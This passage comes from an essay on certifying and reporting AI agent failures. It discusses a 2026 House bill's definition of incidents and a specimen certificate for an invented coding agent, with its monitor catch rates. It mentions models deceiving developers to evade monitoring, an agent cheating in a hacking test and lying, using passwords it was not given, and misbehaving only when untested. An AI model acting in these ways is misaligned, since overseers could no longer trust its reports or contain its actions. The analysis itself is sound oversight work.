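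Reporting rules need to cover this period too. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill drafted in July, counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The exception for evaluations is reasonable, since otherwise every test that succeeded in eliciting deception could become a reportable incident. But it could still cause arguments if, for example, an agent cheats in a hacking test and then lies about it, because the developer would have to say whether the test was designed to elicit the lie.

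Restrictions can limit the damage from the hardest failure, even though they can't show that it is absent. An agent with no route to a payment system can't misuse it, whatever its tendencies. This protection works only if the agent can't get around the restrictions, so someone has to test them against models at least as capable as the one they will hold.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an invented coding agent, and all its numbers are invented.

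| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure covered | Acting outside the authorised task, for instance by using a password that the user didn't supply. The claimed rate is below 1 in 2,000 coding tasks. |
| Failure not covered | Misbehaviour that appears only when the model doesn't think it is being tested |
| Proxy | 37,500 different simulated tasks, based on recent real ones. The monitor flagged no violations. |
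| Evidence linking them | The monitor caught 80% of the violations that testers had planted in other records. For three earlier models, the rate in use was at most five times the simulated rate. |
| Conditions of use | The tested version, tools and instructions only. One agent at a time, in a sealed copy of the customer's files. A person approves every change. |
| Extra monitoring | An outside evaluator reviews 1,000 randomly chosen real tasks a month and can publish the results. |
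| Expiry | After six months, or at once if the developer changes the model, its tools or the monitor |

The claimed rate comes from the proxy and the linking evidence. Because the monitor catches only 80% of violations, 37,500 clean tasks count as 30,000. The rule of three then puts the simulated rate below 1 in 10,000, and multiplying that bound by five gives a claimed rate of 1 in 2,000.

The factor of five is the weakest part, since it is based on three models and the next one may not follow the pattern. The extra monitoring is meant to replace it. After six months the evaluator will have reviewed 6,000 real tasks. If all are clean, and the reviewers would have caught any violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the violation rate. A renewed certificate could then be based on real use instead of the simulation.

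The second row would remain. The certifier could move that failure into the first row only with evidence linking a test to it, and nobody has that evidence yet. Until someone does, the sealed copy and the human approval have to provide the protection that the 38-month wait provides for carrots.
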